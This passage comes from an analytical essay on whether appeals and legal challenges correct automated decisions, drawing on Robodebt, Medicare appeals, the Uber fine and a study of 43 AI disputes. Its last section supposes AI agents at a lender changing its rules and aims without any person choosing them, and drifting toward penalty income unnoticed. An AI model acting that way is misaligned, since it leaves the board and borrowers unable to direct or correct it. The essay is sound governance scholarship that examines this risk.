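The lender wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year. If a share *a* of them appeal and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, it corrects 3,000 × *a* × *s* errors. If 5% appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the lender corrects 120 errors, or 4% of the total.

| Share of the wrongly refused who appeal | Half of them win | 80% win | All of them win |
|---|---|---|---|
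| 5% | 75 (2.5%) | 120 (4%) | 150 (5%) |
| 10% | 150 (5%) | 240 (8%) | 300 (10%) |
| 50% | 750 (25%) | 1,200 (40%) | 1,500 (50%) |

When few people appeal, a better reviewer makes little difference. If a lender wrongly refuses 3,000 applicants and 5% of them appeal, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would correct 120 of the errors, and a perfect reviewer would correct 150. If 10% appealed, the first reviewer would correct 240. For that reviewer to correct half of the errors, 62.5% of the wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal, about three times the highest appeal rate at any large Medicare Advantage insurer.

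The lender would probably publish only the 80% reversal rate, because it doesn't know how many people it has wrongly refused. It can't work that number out from the reversal rate, which depends on who appeals. Suppose 5% of the 27,000 people whom the lender correctly refused also appeal, and the reviewer mistakenly reverses one in ten of the refusals they appeal. That adds 1,350 appeals and 135 successes, so the reversal rate falls from 80% to 17%. The number of wrong refusals hasn't changed, and appeals still correct 4% of them.

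The Medicare figures have the same limitation. Even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9% (if every unappealed denial was right) to about 98% (if every unappealed denial was wrong).

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If so, denials that nobody appeals are wrong less often than those that people do appeal. Some figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs, fit this pattern. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed 1.5% and won 63.9%. But for certain hospital outpatient services, they appealed 6.6% and won 22.2%, so a lower appeal rate does not always mean stronger appeals. Some people with strong cases may also be too ill or too busy to appeal.

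The lender could find out by reviewing a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed them. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of 500 files and found 50 wrong refusals, the lender could estimate that about 10% of its refusals were wrong, give or take 2.6 percentage points. The review would take 250 hours and would also correct the 50 errors, most of which the applicants would never have challenged. An AI-run lender has no good excuse for skipping this check, since its records are already in order and its agents could prepare the files. But somebody has to require the check, and the reviewer has to be able to recognize a mistake.

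### Why people do not appeal

Some people don't know they have anything to appeal. The Danish report warns that a platform may receive few complaints because its users agree with its decisions, or because it never clearly told them it had restricted their posts.

An older survey by Sarah Myers West asked 519 social media users about moderation. According to Lyons and colleagues, 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. That pessimism had some basis, since many of those who did appeal received no instructions, no answer or no access to a human. Nearly half of the respondents had appealed, a far higher share than in the Medicare figures, so the survey probably attracted users with a grievance. It is useful for understanding why people did not appeal, but not for estimating how many people do.

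European law now requires large platforms to provide a complaints process and to tell users about it, which should remove some of these obstacles, but it can't do much about the effort of building a case. For one study in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a scenario in which an algorithm helps to detect illegal holiday rentals. She did not limit the study to one person appealing to one organization, and the interviews suggest that contesting a decision is cooperative work. Whether people can do it depends on the officials they deal with and on third parties who help them understand the decision and support them.

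A bank clerk or advice worker who read the decorator's refusal letter might notice that her job was the problem and tell her that others had made the same complaint. The lender has no clerks, but its agents could explain the decision at any hour and in any language, which might help many applicants more than a clerk available only on weekdays. The agents work for the lender, however, so she would still need someone on her side.

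Yurrita Semperena also tested explanations, human intervention and a way to appeal, which she takes Article 22(3) of the GDPR to call for. In an online experiment, explanations and appeal mechanisms made people rate the information they received and the procedure as fairer, but the experiment found no such effect for human oversight. A follow-up that combined interviews with a large survey did find that human intervention made people see decisions as fairer. Their view also depended on who the decision makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from. She concludes that human intervention should mean more than a person making the final decision.

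These results are a reason to offer appeals even to people who may never use them. They also point to the risk that an appeals process could make applicants feel fairly treated without correcting many errors. If the lender tested different versions of its appeals page and kept the one that applicants rated fairest, that version might not be the one that reversed the most wrong refusals.

### Whether reviewers defer to the first decision

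A review achieves little if the reviewer repeats the original decision. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm reviewing another algorithm's decision would do that. It would if it were the same model with the same data. If the lender's appeals agent ran the decorator's unchanged file through the same scoring model, the score would again be 0.66. A human reviewer who trusted the score could also repeat the decision.

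Insurers reversed four-fifths of the denials that people appealed, which shows that reviewers do not always defer to the original decision. But many of those appeals may have included new documents, and it is easier for a reviewer to change a decision because of new evidence than to say that a colleague or a machine misjudged the original evidence.

Social media disputes are closer to that harder test, since a post is usually the same on appeal as it was when the platform judged it. Appeals Centre Europe applies the platform's own rules and still disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. However, the Centre is an independent body, and people may bring it mostly the worst decisions.

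Platforms also reverse many of their own decisions, but their reports do not show whether people or algorithms review the complaints. Instagram receives more than a million complaints a month and decides them in a median of 12 minutes, which suggests that algorithms review many of them, though a large staff might manage it. If algorithms do review most complaints, automated review can change an automated decision, perhaps because the second system is more careful or has the user's explanation as well as the post. This would be encouraging for someone who wants an AI-run organization to correct its mistakes cheaply, but it would not mean that any human had learned about the mistakes.

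Automatic outside review may lead insurers to reverse more of their own denials. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no such automatic step. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. KFF cites a suggestion from the US health department's inspector general that insurers review their own denials more carefully when they know an outsider will check them. The programs differ in other ways, including the people and treatments they cover, so the independent check may explain only part of the gap.

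The lender could adopt the same arrangement by sending every refusal that its reviewer confirmed to an outside body. If 1,500 people appealed and the reviewer confirmed 1,245 of the refusals, the outside body would need about 620 hours to review them at half an hour each. The reviewer would then have a reason to consider each appeal carefully, and applicants would not have to file a second appeal themselves.

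### When appealing becomes easy

AI could also help applicants by reading the refusal letter, requesting the file and writing the appeal. This could save them hours, and it would help most where people now give up because they don't know what to write. If it raised the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal from 5% to 50%, the lender would correct 1,200 errors instead of 120.

But the program would be just as easy for everyone else to use. If all 30,000 people whom the lender refuses appealed, the reviews would take 15,000 hours at half an hour each, enough work for about nine full-time reviewers. If the reviewers were as accurate as before, they would correct 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong refusals. They would also approve one in ten of the other 27,000 applicants, or 2,700 people who did not meet the lender's standard. The process would then create more mistakes than it corrected. Well-written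 appeals could make this worse if the writing swayed reviewers, though a program that attached the right documents could also make weak cases easier to spot.

Complaint bodies can already face sharp rises in workload. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It had begun to cover more platforms and to accept disputes about suspended accounts, and it attributes the record number in March to user groups. Its decisions took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone whose income depends on a suspended account.

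An organization with too many appeals could hire more reviewers, automate the reviews or discourage people from appealing. Platforms may already be discouraging some appeals. Under the Digital Services Act they can suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, more than 90% of them at YouTube. The platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for baseless reports of other people's content.

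Some such limit is reasonable, since one person with a program could send thousands of appeals and delay everyone else's. But the lender would decide which appeals were baseless. If its reviewer checked only whether the agents had applied the scoring rule correctly, every appeal from someone with irregular income and an accurate file would look baseless. People who kept objecting to the rule could then lose the right to appeal.

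## Whether successful challenges change the rule

People who object to a rule can keep winning their appeals without changing it. In Australia, a tribunal questioned the method behind Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme, in hundreds of cases, but the government kept using the method for years.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, so many people with part-time or casual work report their income every two weeks. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, a computer compared these reports with the income that employers had declared to the tax office, often for a much longer period. If the figures did not match, the two departments that ran the scheme asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or the departments rejected the explanation, the system divided the employer's figure evenly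 across the fortnights and assumed that the person had earned the average in each one. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that in most cases no official took part.

Suppose a student had no job for the first half of a year and received a benefit of $600 a fortnight. In the second half she earned $2,000 a fortnight and claimed nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $200 a fortnight. The student claimed only while she earned nothing, so every payment was correct.

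Her employer declared 26,000 for the year, which averages 1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count her as earning 1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and calculate that she should have received (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = 400 less each time. Although she owes nothing, it would bill her for 13 × 400 = 5,200 plus a 10% "recovery fee", a total of 5,720.

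Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But only 7% of the people concerned had earnings that stable, according to the department's own data, which Terry Carney cites in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). Carney, a law professor, sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years and became one of the scheme's best-known critics.

Before Robodebt, staff picked out the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year, and asked employers for records. The automated scheme produced up to 20,000 debts a week and left people to disprove them, sometimes for income they had earned five years earlier. The scheme used simple division, not AI, but the department had still handed a very large number of decisions to a machine. In this example, the individual debt was the case, income averaging was the rule, and saving money was the aim.

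### More than 400 rulings

Someone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after the department had reviewed its own decision. The tribunal's first tier heard these appeals in private, normally without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. The losing side could appeal to a second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision. Each time the department lost at the first tier, it could seek a public ruling on whether averaging was lawful, or give up that one debt and leave the decision unpublished.

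The government never appealed. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt counted 431 first-tier tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, told parliament that the commission had found 424. Carney gives 220, but he counts only rulings that averaging was unlawful. The commission also counted decisions in which the tribunal was merely not satisfied that the debt was accurate, which may explain most of the gap.

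The 114 decisions in the department's favour were weaker than they look because, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission found that they were made without considering the laws that might make averaging unlawful. The department still used the disagreement among tribunal members as a reason to continue.

Carney made the first of five rulings against averaging in March 2017. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written argument left two of the questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Its lawyers then decided they had no grounds for an appeal. In May 2018, a recommendation against appealing another case warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department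 also did not tell the tribunal or later applicants about earlier rulings, so each applicant had to win the same argument again.

Some officials did not know about the rulings. The law required the head of the department to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody passed these on. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read Carney's ruling, and told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. An AI-run organization would not have this excuse, because its agents could read 13,000 decisions in an afternoon. But the lawyers who advised against appealing had read the rulings and knew what was at stake. Agents with a savings target might well give the same advice.

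Losing these cases also cost the department little. It raised about 794,000 false debts worth A$1.751 billion, or roughly A$2,200 each. If the debts in the 431 cases were of average size, giving up all of them would have cost the department less than A$1 million, about 0.05% of the total. People may have been more likely to challenge large debts, but even if the challenged debts were ten times the average, the department would have kept more than 99% of the money.

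The department lost so few cases because so few people reached the tribunal. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) estimates that about one debt in 2,000 reached an outside review. People first had to go through two reviews inside the department, only one of which the law required. They also needed a formal decision before they could appeal, and the department often delayed or refused to make one.

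### The case that survived a settlement

A court eventually ended the scheme, though not through the test case that a woman named Masterton brought in February 2019. In May, shortly before the hearing, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. SCHUFA had tried something similar with OQ.

The government also reduced the debt in the second test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, to zero. But it had already collected some of the money and would not pay interest on it, so there was still a dispute to decide. In November 2019, the Federal Court ruled that the debt was unlawful because an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. That month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averages. If the government had paid the interest, the scheme might have continued until someone brought a third case.

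A class action followed on behalf of everyone affected, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off the A$1.751 billion in debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Almost none of these people had been to the tribunal. A court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

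Carney concludes that only the courts brought the scheme down, and only on a point of law. Other efforts failed to stop the debts. Campaigners gathered stories under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated in 2017, but officials concealed legal advice that the scheme was probably unlawful. A 2018 article by Carney helped prompt the department to ask an outside law firm for its opinion. The firm concluded in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but the department never had the draft finalized. These efforts probably made a court case more likely, so "only the courts" may be a little too strong.

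The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* records that the judge who approved the class action settlement thought the harm "could have been avoided" if the government had either heeded the tribunal or appealed. That is true of an unlawful scheme, but Carney doubts that an equally inaccurate legal one would have ended without a change of government. The irregular earner refused by the invented lender may be in this position, since no law forbids the lender's rule.

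### Connecting rulings to rules

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that officials identify important tribunal rulings and show them to the head of the department, and that the tribunal publish first-tier welfare decisions with wider implications. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal with a new one that has stronger powers:

- It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy.
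- It can compel a department to attend a hearing.
- Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems that appear in its cases.
- It can send an important case to a panel of senior members, whose decision other members must take into account.

Parliament also revived an independent council that can investigate systemic problems and publish its findings. Kyrou, the judge who leads the tribunal, believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers. A department could still settle a case before the senior panel ruled on it, but the president could report the problem anyway.

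The results so far are mixed. In 2024, a panel of senior members found that the department had been assigning some people's earnings to the wrong fortnights. Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly, and the president made the first report of a systemic problem under the new law. But the council declined to investigate. Departments have three months to say what they will do about such a report, but nothing guarantees that they will fix the problem.

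The tribunal missed another fault. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system suspends or cancels the benefits of jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. By law, people who lost touch with their employment service had 28 days to reconnect after receiving notice, but the system started counting earlier, on the day of the missed contact. This put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefits, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026). An ombudsman's investigation and an outside audit exposed how far the system had departed from the law. A tribunal can notice patterns only in the cases it hears, and very few people appeal.

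A government that knows about a fault can still decide not to fix it. British courts and officials dealt with a similar problem in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, where payments rose and fell because of when people received their wages. Carney writes that the government refused to change the system on the ground that rebuilding it would cost too much.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

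A regulator can act on a whole practice instead of one person's case. By October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that automatically blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The software also closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

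The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted the complaints to the French data protection authority, which passed them to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

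The finding therefore rests on the prohibition in Article 22, not on the right to contest. Because Uber had let a machine make these decisions alone, no driver had to prove that a particular accusation of fraud was false or that a customer's rating was unfair. This made the complaints much more powerful than 171 separate appeals. The fine comes to about €4.8 million per complainant, far more than Uber could have lost by restoring each complainant's account.

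Still, the drivers' gains are uncertain. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber has stopped the practice, but the complaints or the investigation, rather than the fine, may have prompted that change. The fine is a penalty, so it does not repay the income the drivers lost.

The finding also leaves part of the rule unchanged. The authority objected to how Uber made the decisions, while a driver might object to a company taking away someone's livelihood over customers' ratings at all. Uber could presumably keep the same ratings threshold if a person with real authority considered each case. A similar finding against the invented lender would mean it had to hire people to decide on applications, but they could keep refusing irregular earners.

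### Forty-three public disputes

Robodebt and the Uber fine are only two disputes, and both are unusually large. Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in a wider set. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and added cases from two earlier studies and the press, for a total of 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organization, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new. The final 43 cases include neither Robodebt nor the Uber fine.

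The study covers four kinds of challenger: people harmed by a system, public interest groups, employees and professional bodies, and regulators. It includes regulators because they too can struggle to enforce their demands on a company. Challengers often began with a single bad result, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match, then questioned the system's design, the organization's practices, or whether anyone should use AI for that purpose. A few objected to the data centres that support the system.

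The organizations usually resisted. The study groups their responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and answered for its own actions |
| Denying or playing down harm | Officials in Arkansas pointed to people whose hours of home care had gone up, when nearly half had lost hours |
| Restricting who can challenge, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
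| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called an exam grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon continued to monitor warehouse workers in France while it appealed against a fine for doing so |

Australia's welfare department used several of these, and above all the last. It gave up individual debts and kept the system that produced them.

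Pi and colleagues sort the outcomes into four levels. The numbers below come from adding up the results in their case table, and one dispute can count at several levels.

| Level of outcome | What changed | Disputes out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Somebody received compensation or got a decision reversed | 7 |
| System | The organization repaired the system or stopped using it | 21 |
| Policy or institution | A law, a policy or the way an organization works | 15 |
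| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing, or the dispute is still going on | 20 |

Far more of the study's disputes changed a system than won anything for an individual, but this pattern is very unlikely to be typical. In all seven disputes where individuals got a remedy, the system or a policy changed as well. Australia alone produced hundreds of disputes in which somebody was paid and nothing else changed, but the tribunal that heard them did not publish its decisions. The study relies on news reports, court documents and official statements, which quiet settlements seldom produce. Pi and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards publicized disputes.

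### Exam grades, home care and a trade secret

Three of the 43 disputes ended very differently, although each concerned a public body that used a formula to decide what people would get.

In the summer of 2020, the pandemic kept British students from sitting their exams, and an algorithm helped decide their A-level grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and pupils at state schools did worst. After nationwide protests and threats of legal action, the government dropped the algorithm within days and used the teachers' grades instead. This corrected everyone's results, including those of students who had never complained.

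The students had several advantages. They all got their results at the same time, so they could quickly see that others had the same problem. It was clear who was responsible. And the government could replace the algorithm with the teachers' assessments, which were already done. An organization that has replaced its staff with agents may have no such alternative ready, which would make it slower to give up a bad rule even if it wanted to.

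The Arkansas dispute took seven years. The state had begun using a scoring tool to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people would get through Medicaid, and in 2016 nearly half of them faced severe cuts. Legal aid groups sued on their behalf. The state argued that people should first exhaust its own appeals procedure, which would have limited the dispute to individual cases, but judges rejected this argument. Documents the state had to disclose showed that the tool failed to account for some medical conditions.

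Pi and colleagues give two accounts of how this ended. In one, the state paid people what they had lost and made exceptions for those who sued, but resisted audits and would not withdraw the algorithm. In the other, a court invalidated the tool, the state replaced it in 2019, and a 2023 settlement required the state to pay damages and explain any future cuts in detail. The first account may describe an earlier stage of the dispute. If so, the state did what Australia did for as long as it could, then changed the rule when a court forced it to.

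The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, also concerned a formula for Medicaid budgets. It began in 2012 and had not ended by 2026. When the state called the formula a trade secret, the people whose care it had cut switched from arguing that the formula was wrong to arguing that the state had denied them due process, because they could not contest a cut that nobody would explain. This argument led to a 2017 settlement that required the state to replace the formula and improve people's rights to appeal.

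The state then failed to carry it out. In March 2025, a court held the state in contempt and appointed an outside official, called a special master, to supervise the work. In 2017, Idaho would have counted as a case in which a challenge changed the rule, but the people who brought the challenge were still waiting for the state to comply eight years later.

### How a challenge reaches the rule

Pi and colleagues name five factors that helped or held back the challenges they studied:

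- whether the harm was concrete and clearly somebody's responsibility;
- whether challengers had allies and publicity;
- what it would cost the organization to give in, including whether it had an alternative;
- whether anyone could enforce a result;
- how the challengers described the problem.

Organized opposition and strong evidence do not make up for weak enforcement. Clearview AI faced organized opponents and well-documented violations in Europe, where data protection authorities fined it a total of €95.7 million. It has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU. By contrast, authors who sued the AI company Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books had a court that could make it pay. Anthropic agreed to a settlement of at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files. An AI-run organization needs few staff and little property, so it could easily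 set itself up where its critics have no court that can make it pay.

The five factors summarize the 43 stories reasonably well, but they leave out the forum's powers, which matter most in the comparison with Robodebt. The applicants at the Australian tribunal had concrete harm, a responsible department, a convincing argument and a forum that agreed with them, yet the department did not change its rule. Much of the reason is that a first-tier ruling cancelled one debt and remained private. The Federal Court's ruling in *Amato* also concerned one person's debt, but it was public, and the government could not go on raising the same kind of debt without inviting hundreds of thousands of people to rely on the ruling. In the Uber case, the authority judged the practice itself.

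To change a rule, a challenge also has to continue despite the organization's attempts to end it early. The government ended Masterton's case by giving her what she wanted, and nearly ended Amato's the same way. This would have been much harder to do with the 171 French drivers, because they complained together through an association and because a regulator can continue an investigation after a complainant loses interest. This is a practical argument for the group claims and public registers that structural critics propose. A register of the 431 decisions would have let the second successful applicant cite the first applicant's case.

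The challengers need not be the people affected. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly demanded that thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, using an algorithm that treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Parents had disputed the demands since 2013, but only bodies that could examine all the files together established what was wrong with the rule. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, a parliamentary inquiry followed, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Compensation and reform were still under way years later.

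### Whether any challenge reached the aim

None of the appeals or lawsuits over individual decisions described here changed an organization's aim. *Amato* did not change the purpose of Robodebt. Averaging was unlawful, but the government could still seek savings by recovering overpayments in other ways. The Uber finding does not address Uber's aim in removing drivers with low ratings, and Idaho and Arkansas may still limit spending on home care.

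Some of the other disputes in the study came closer. After the press revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping the US military analyse drone footage under Project Maven, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. They objected to the project's purpose, not to how well the software worked. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

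In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Its terms prevent the companies from withdrawing services because of a boycott. Hundreds of workers have protested against the contract without success. Google may not have written the terms with its own employees in mind, but because of them, employee protest no longer works as it did in 2018.

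San Francisco residents also challenged a purpose when a coalition of 26 organizations campaigned against facial recognition before the city had adopted it widely. In May 2019, the city's elected board voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies from using it. The board also required public approval for new surveillance tools. Voters weakened that requirement in March 2024, so the police can now use a new tool for up to a year before asking for approval.

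Both groups had leverage over the organization that didn't depend on a right to appeal, because Google needed its engineers and San Francisco's board needed votes. Borrowers have no such leverage over the hypothetical lender. They could ask a legislature to ban the search for late payers, as campaigners asked San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but someone would first have to discover the search.

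## Whether contestation keeps humans in direction of an organization staffed by AI

People can object to what the lender's agents are doing only if somebody knows about it, and an AI-run organization may have nobody who does. Its agents could make each decision, hear each challenge and revise the rules in response. Suppose the invented lender's agents do all of this faster and more fairly than any people it could hire. Those who trust contestation could call the lender a success because good objections change what it does, but critics could reply that no person at the lender has decided anything.

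### One objection, from the case to the aim

The decorator with the accurate file appeals and submits records of her ten years of rent payments. The appeals agent considers them, raises her score from 0.66 to 0.82 and approves the loan. In the EU she could insist on human intervention under Article 22, but the agent reaches the right answer without it.

The agent then looks for similar cases, without needing a human to notice a pattern first. It finds that 400 people with irregular incomes sent rent records with their appeals this year, and that the records lifted 260 of them above the threshold.

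Next, the agents change the rule and start asking every applicant for records of their rent payments. They also write to the people with irregular incomes who were refused and never appealed. The agents have a good reason to do this, because a borrower with a 0.82 chance of repaying is worth 0.82 × 1,200 − 0.18 × 2,800 = 480 to the lender on average. The agents at Skyfall's small businesses have already changed one of their own rules after a task got stuck, though that rule only concerned how they share work.

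In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what it would take for one software agent to demand an account of another's conduct, judge the answer and require a change. The remedies they list include redress, which corrects the error, and a guarantee of non-repetition, which changes the process that caused it. The decorator's loan is redress, and the new rule on rent payments comes close to a guarantee of non-repetition. The paper is a research agenda, not a report of a working system, but nothing in it suggests that a person has to take part in either remedy.

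Cranefield and Oren also consider what accountability is for. In human government, it helps control officials, prevent concentrations of power and teach institutions from experience. They think that preventing concentrations of power probably matters less among software agents. That may be true when the agents belong to many owners. But the lender's agents already learn from complaints without human help, so people's main remaining task is to limit the agents' power.

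Now suppose a borrower writes to say that a lender should not make its money from people who pay late. The agents can read her letter, find others like it and set out her argument better than she did. But they can judge it only by the profit target, and late fees are profitable, so they reject it. Her objection might be as sound as the decorator's, which changed a rule because the change made money.

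The agents can change the lender's aim, since they took up the search for late payers without asking anyone. If they dropped it after reading the letter, the borrower would get what she wanted, but the lender would again have an aim that no person chose. Human direction means that people choose the aim, so a human is needed at this step. Capable agents might choose a better aim than the board's profit target, and borrowers might benefit, but the lender would still not be under human direction.

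Human direction also covers rules, so the change to the scoring rule raises a similar problem. People can delegate rules and stay in charge if they can find out what the rules are and change them, as a city council can when it lets officials set parking charges. The lender's board does not understand the scoring rule, so it has handed over the choice of rule without keeping any check on it.

### Responding to reasons when nobody understands the system

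Tracking and tracing, the two conditions of meaningful human control, lead to different conclusions about this lender. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently if the reason had been different. The appeals agent tracks the decorator's rent record, because it would have refused her again if she had missed ten payments.

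The lender may still fail the test when it comes to other kinds of reasons. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the commitments that come with a role. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way perfectly and still ignore its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Likewise, the lender could respond to every fact in every appeal and still ignore the principle that a lender should not seek out people who will struggle to repay.

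A human employee picks up many such principles from training and from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether she sees why they matter. Baum and colleagues think neither method works reliably with AI agents. In their view, whoever deploys the agents therefore has to write the principles down, but the lender's board wrote down only a number.

Tracing requires a person who both understands the system and answers for it. If the lender keeps a human reviewer, that person understands individual files but has no say over the rule. The company that built the AI model knows in general what the model can do, but probably knows nothing about this lender's late fees. The board is the obvious body to hold accountable, but it does not understand what the agents are doing.

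The board could still owe people an answer. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever deploys an agent must answer for the harm it does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If asked why the lender prefers late payers, the board could only say that it did not know. It would then have to explain why it set up a lender it could not understand. That question is fair, and it keeps someone responsible. But it comes after the harm, and a board that can answer it still may not know how to stop the agents from doing something similar later.

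Large companies may already have AI agents that no one is clearly responsible for stopping. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies had let employees create thousands of agents without controls to match, and the specialists feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" without a clear human owner. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance tools and so benefits if the problem looks serious. The paper reports these fears but does not count how many agents lack an owner.

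### Whether an objection directs the organization

How well the lender meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether a system responds to the relevant human moral reasons, which could easily include an applicant's. On this reading, a lender that responds to applicants' reasons partly satisfies the condition even if its board is inattentive.

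Baum and colleagues start with whoever deploys the agent and the reasons that come with the deployer's role, which apply whether or not the deployer cares about them. If lenders owe their customers honesty, a borrower's complaint about a concealed fee strategy is relevant even to a board that thinks only of profit. Other people's reasons come in mainly when the deployer inspects what the agent has done and those affected object. This makes it clearer who has to respond but gives applicants less than the first reading does, because the board still writes the principles.

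On either reading, an objection is usually closer to a veto than to a direction. If the decorator gets the rule against irregular earners withdrawn, the agents can instead ask for rent records, charge a higher interest rate or require a relative to guarantee the loan. She has ruled out one option and the agents choose among the rest, which in Pettit's terms makes her an editor and them the authors.

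People could direct an organization through vetoes alone if they could veto enough of its options. If only three rules were possible, people who could strike out two would in effect choose the third. But the lender's agents can write a new rule every week. If each challenge took 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe, people challenging the rules one at a time could strike out five or six a year, while the agents wrote 52.

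The decorator objected and also suggested that the lender look at rent records instead, which it did. People who contest decisions often have good ideas like this, and an organization that adopts them will be better for it. She influenced the rule in the direction she wanted, but she had no control over it, because the agents would have ignored her if using rent records had not been profitable.

### Two changes that no appeal would reveal

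Suppose the agents discover that people who borrow to furnish a flat for holiday rentals almost always repay. They approve every such application at a low interest rate. In a seaside town with 2,000 flats to rent, the owners of 300 take the offer and stop letting to residents. The owners are delighted and the lender makes money. Tenants compete for 15% fewer flats, and some have to move away.

No applicant has anything to appeal. The tenants never applied for a loan, so they have no decision to contest under Article 22, and they may never learn that one lender financed all 300 owners. The agents learn from applicants, so they would treat the lack of complaints as a reason to expand into the next town. Pi and colleagues found that public interest groups often take up harms like this, which are spread over many people and hard to attribute. A tenants' group might well take up this one if it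 could discover the common lender.

The lender could reasonably say that the council should regulate holiday rentals, and that a bank with human staff would have made the same loans. But a loan officer who lived in the town might have noticed that her neighbours were leaving, and could have mentioned it to her manager. The agents would have to look for this harm, and they have no instruction to do so.

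The second change happens inside the lender. At first, 10% of the borrowers it approves pay late. Each week the agents adjust the scoring rule to earn slightly more, and the share rises by half a percentage point. The lender approves about 1,350 people a week, so the rise adds about seven late payers each week, but chance alone would make the number vary by about 11. After a year the share is 36%, and the lender, which used to earn its money from interest, now earns much of it from penalties.

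Every decision followed the rule in force that week. If a punctual payer appeals a rejection, the reviewer finds that the agents applied the rule properly. An auditor who compares each week with the one before would probably miss the change too. It is obvious only to someone who compares this year with last year, or with a written statement of the lender's purpose.

Baum and colleagues describe a similar drift in an AI secretary that works for the head of a research group. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. The researcher cares about her students and would reject this pattern, but she cannot see it from any single refusal.

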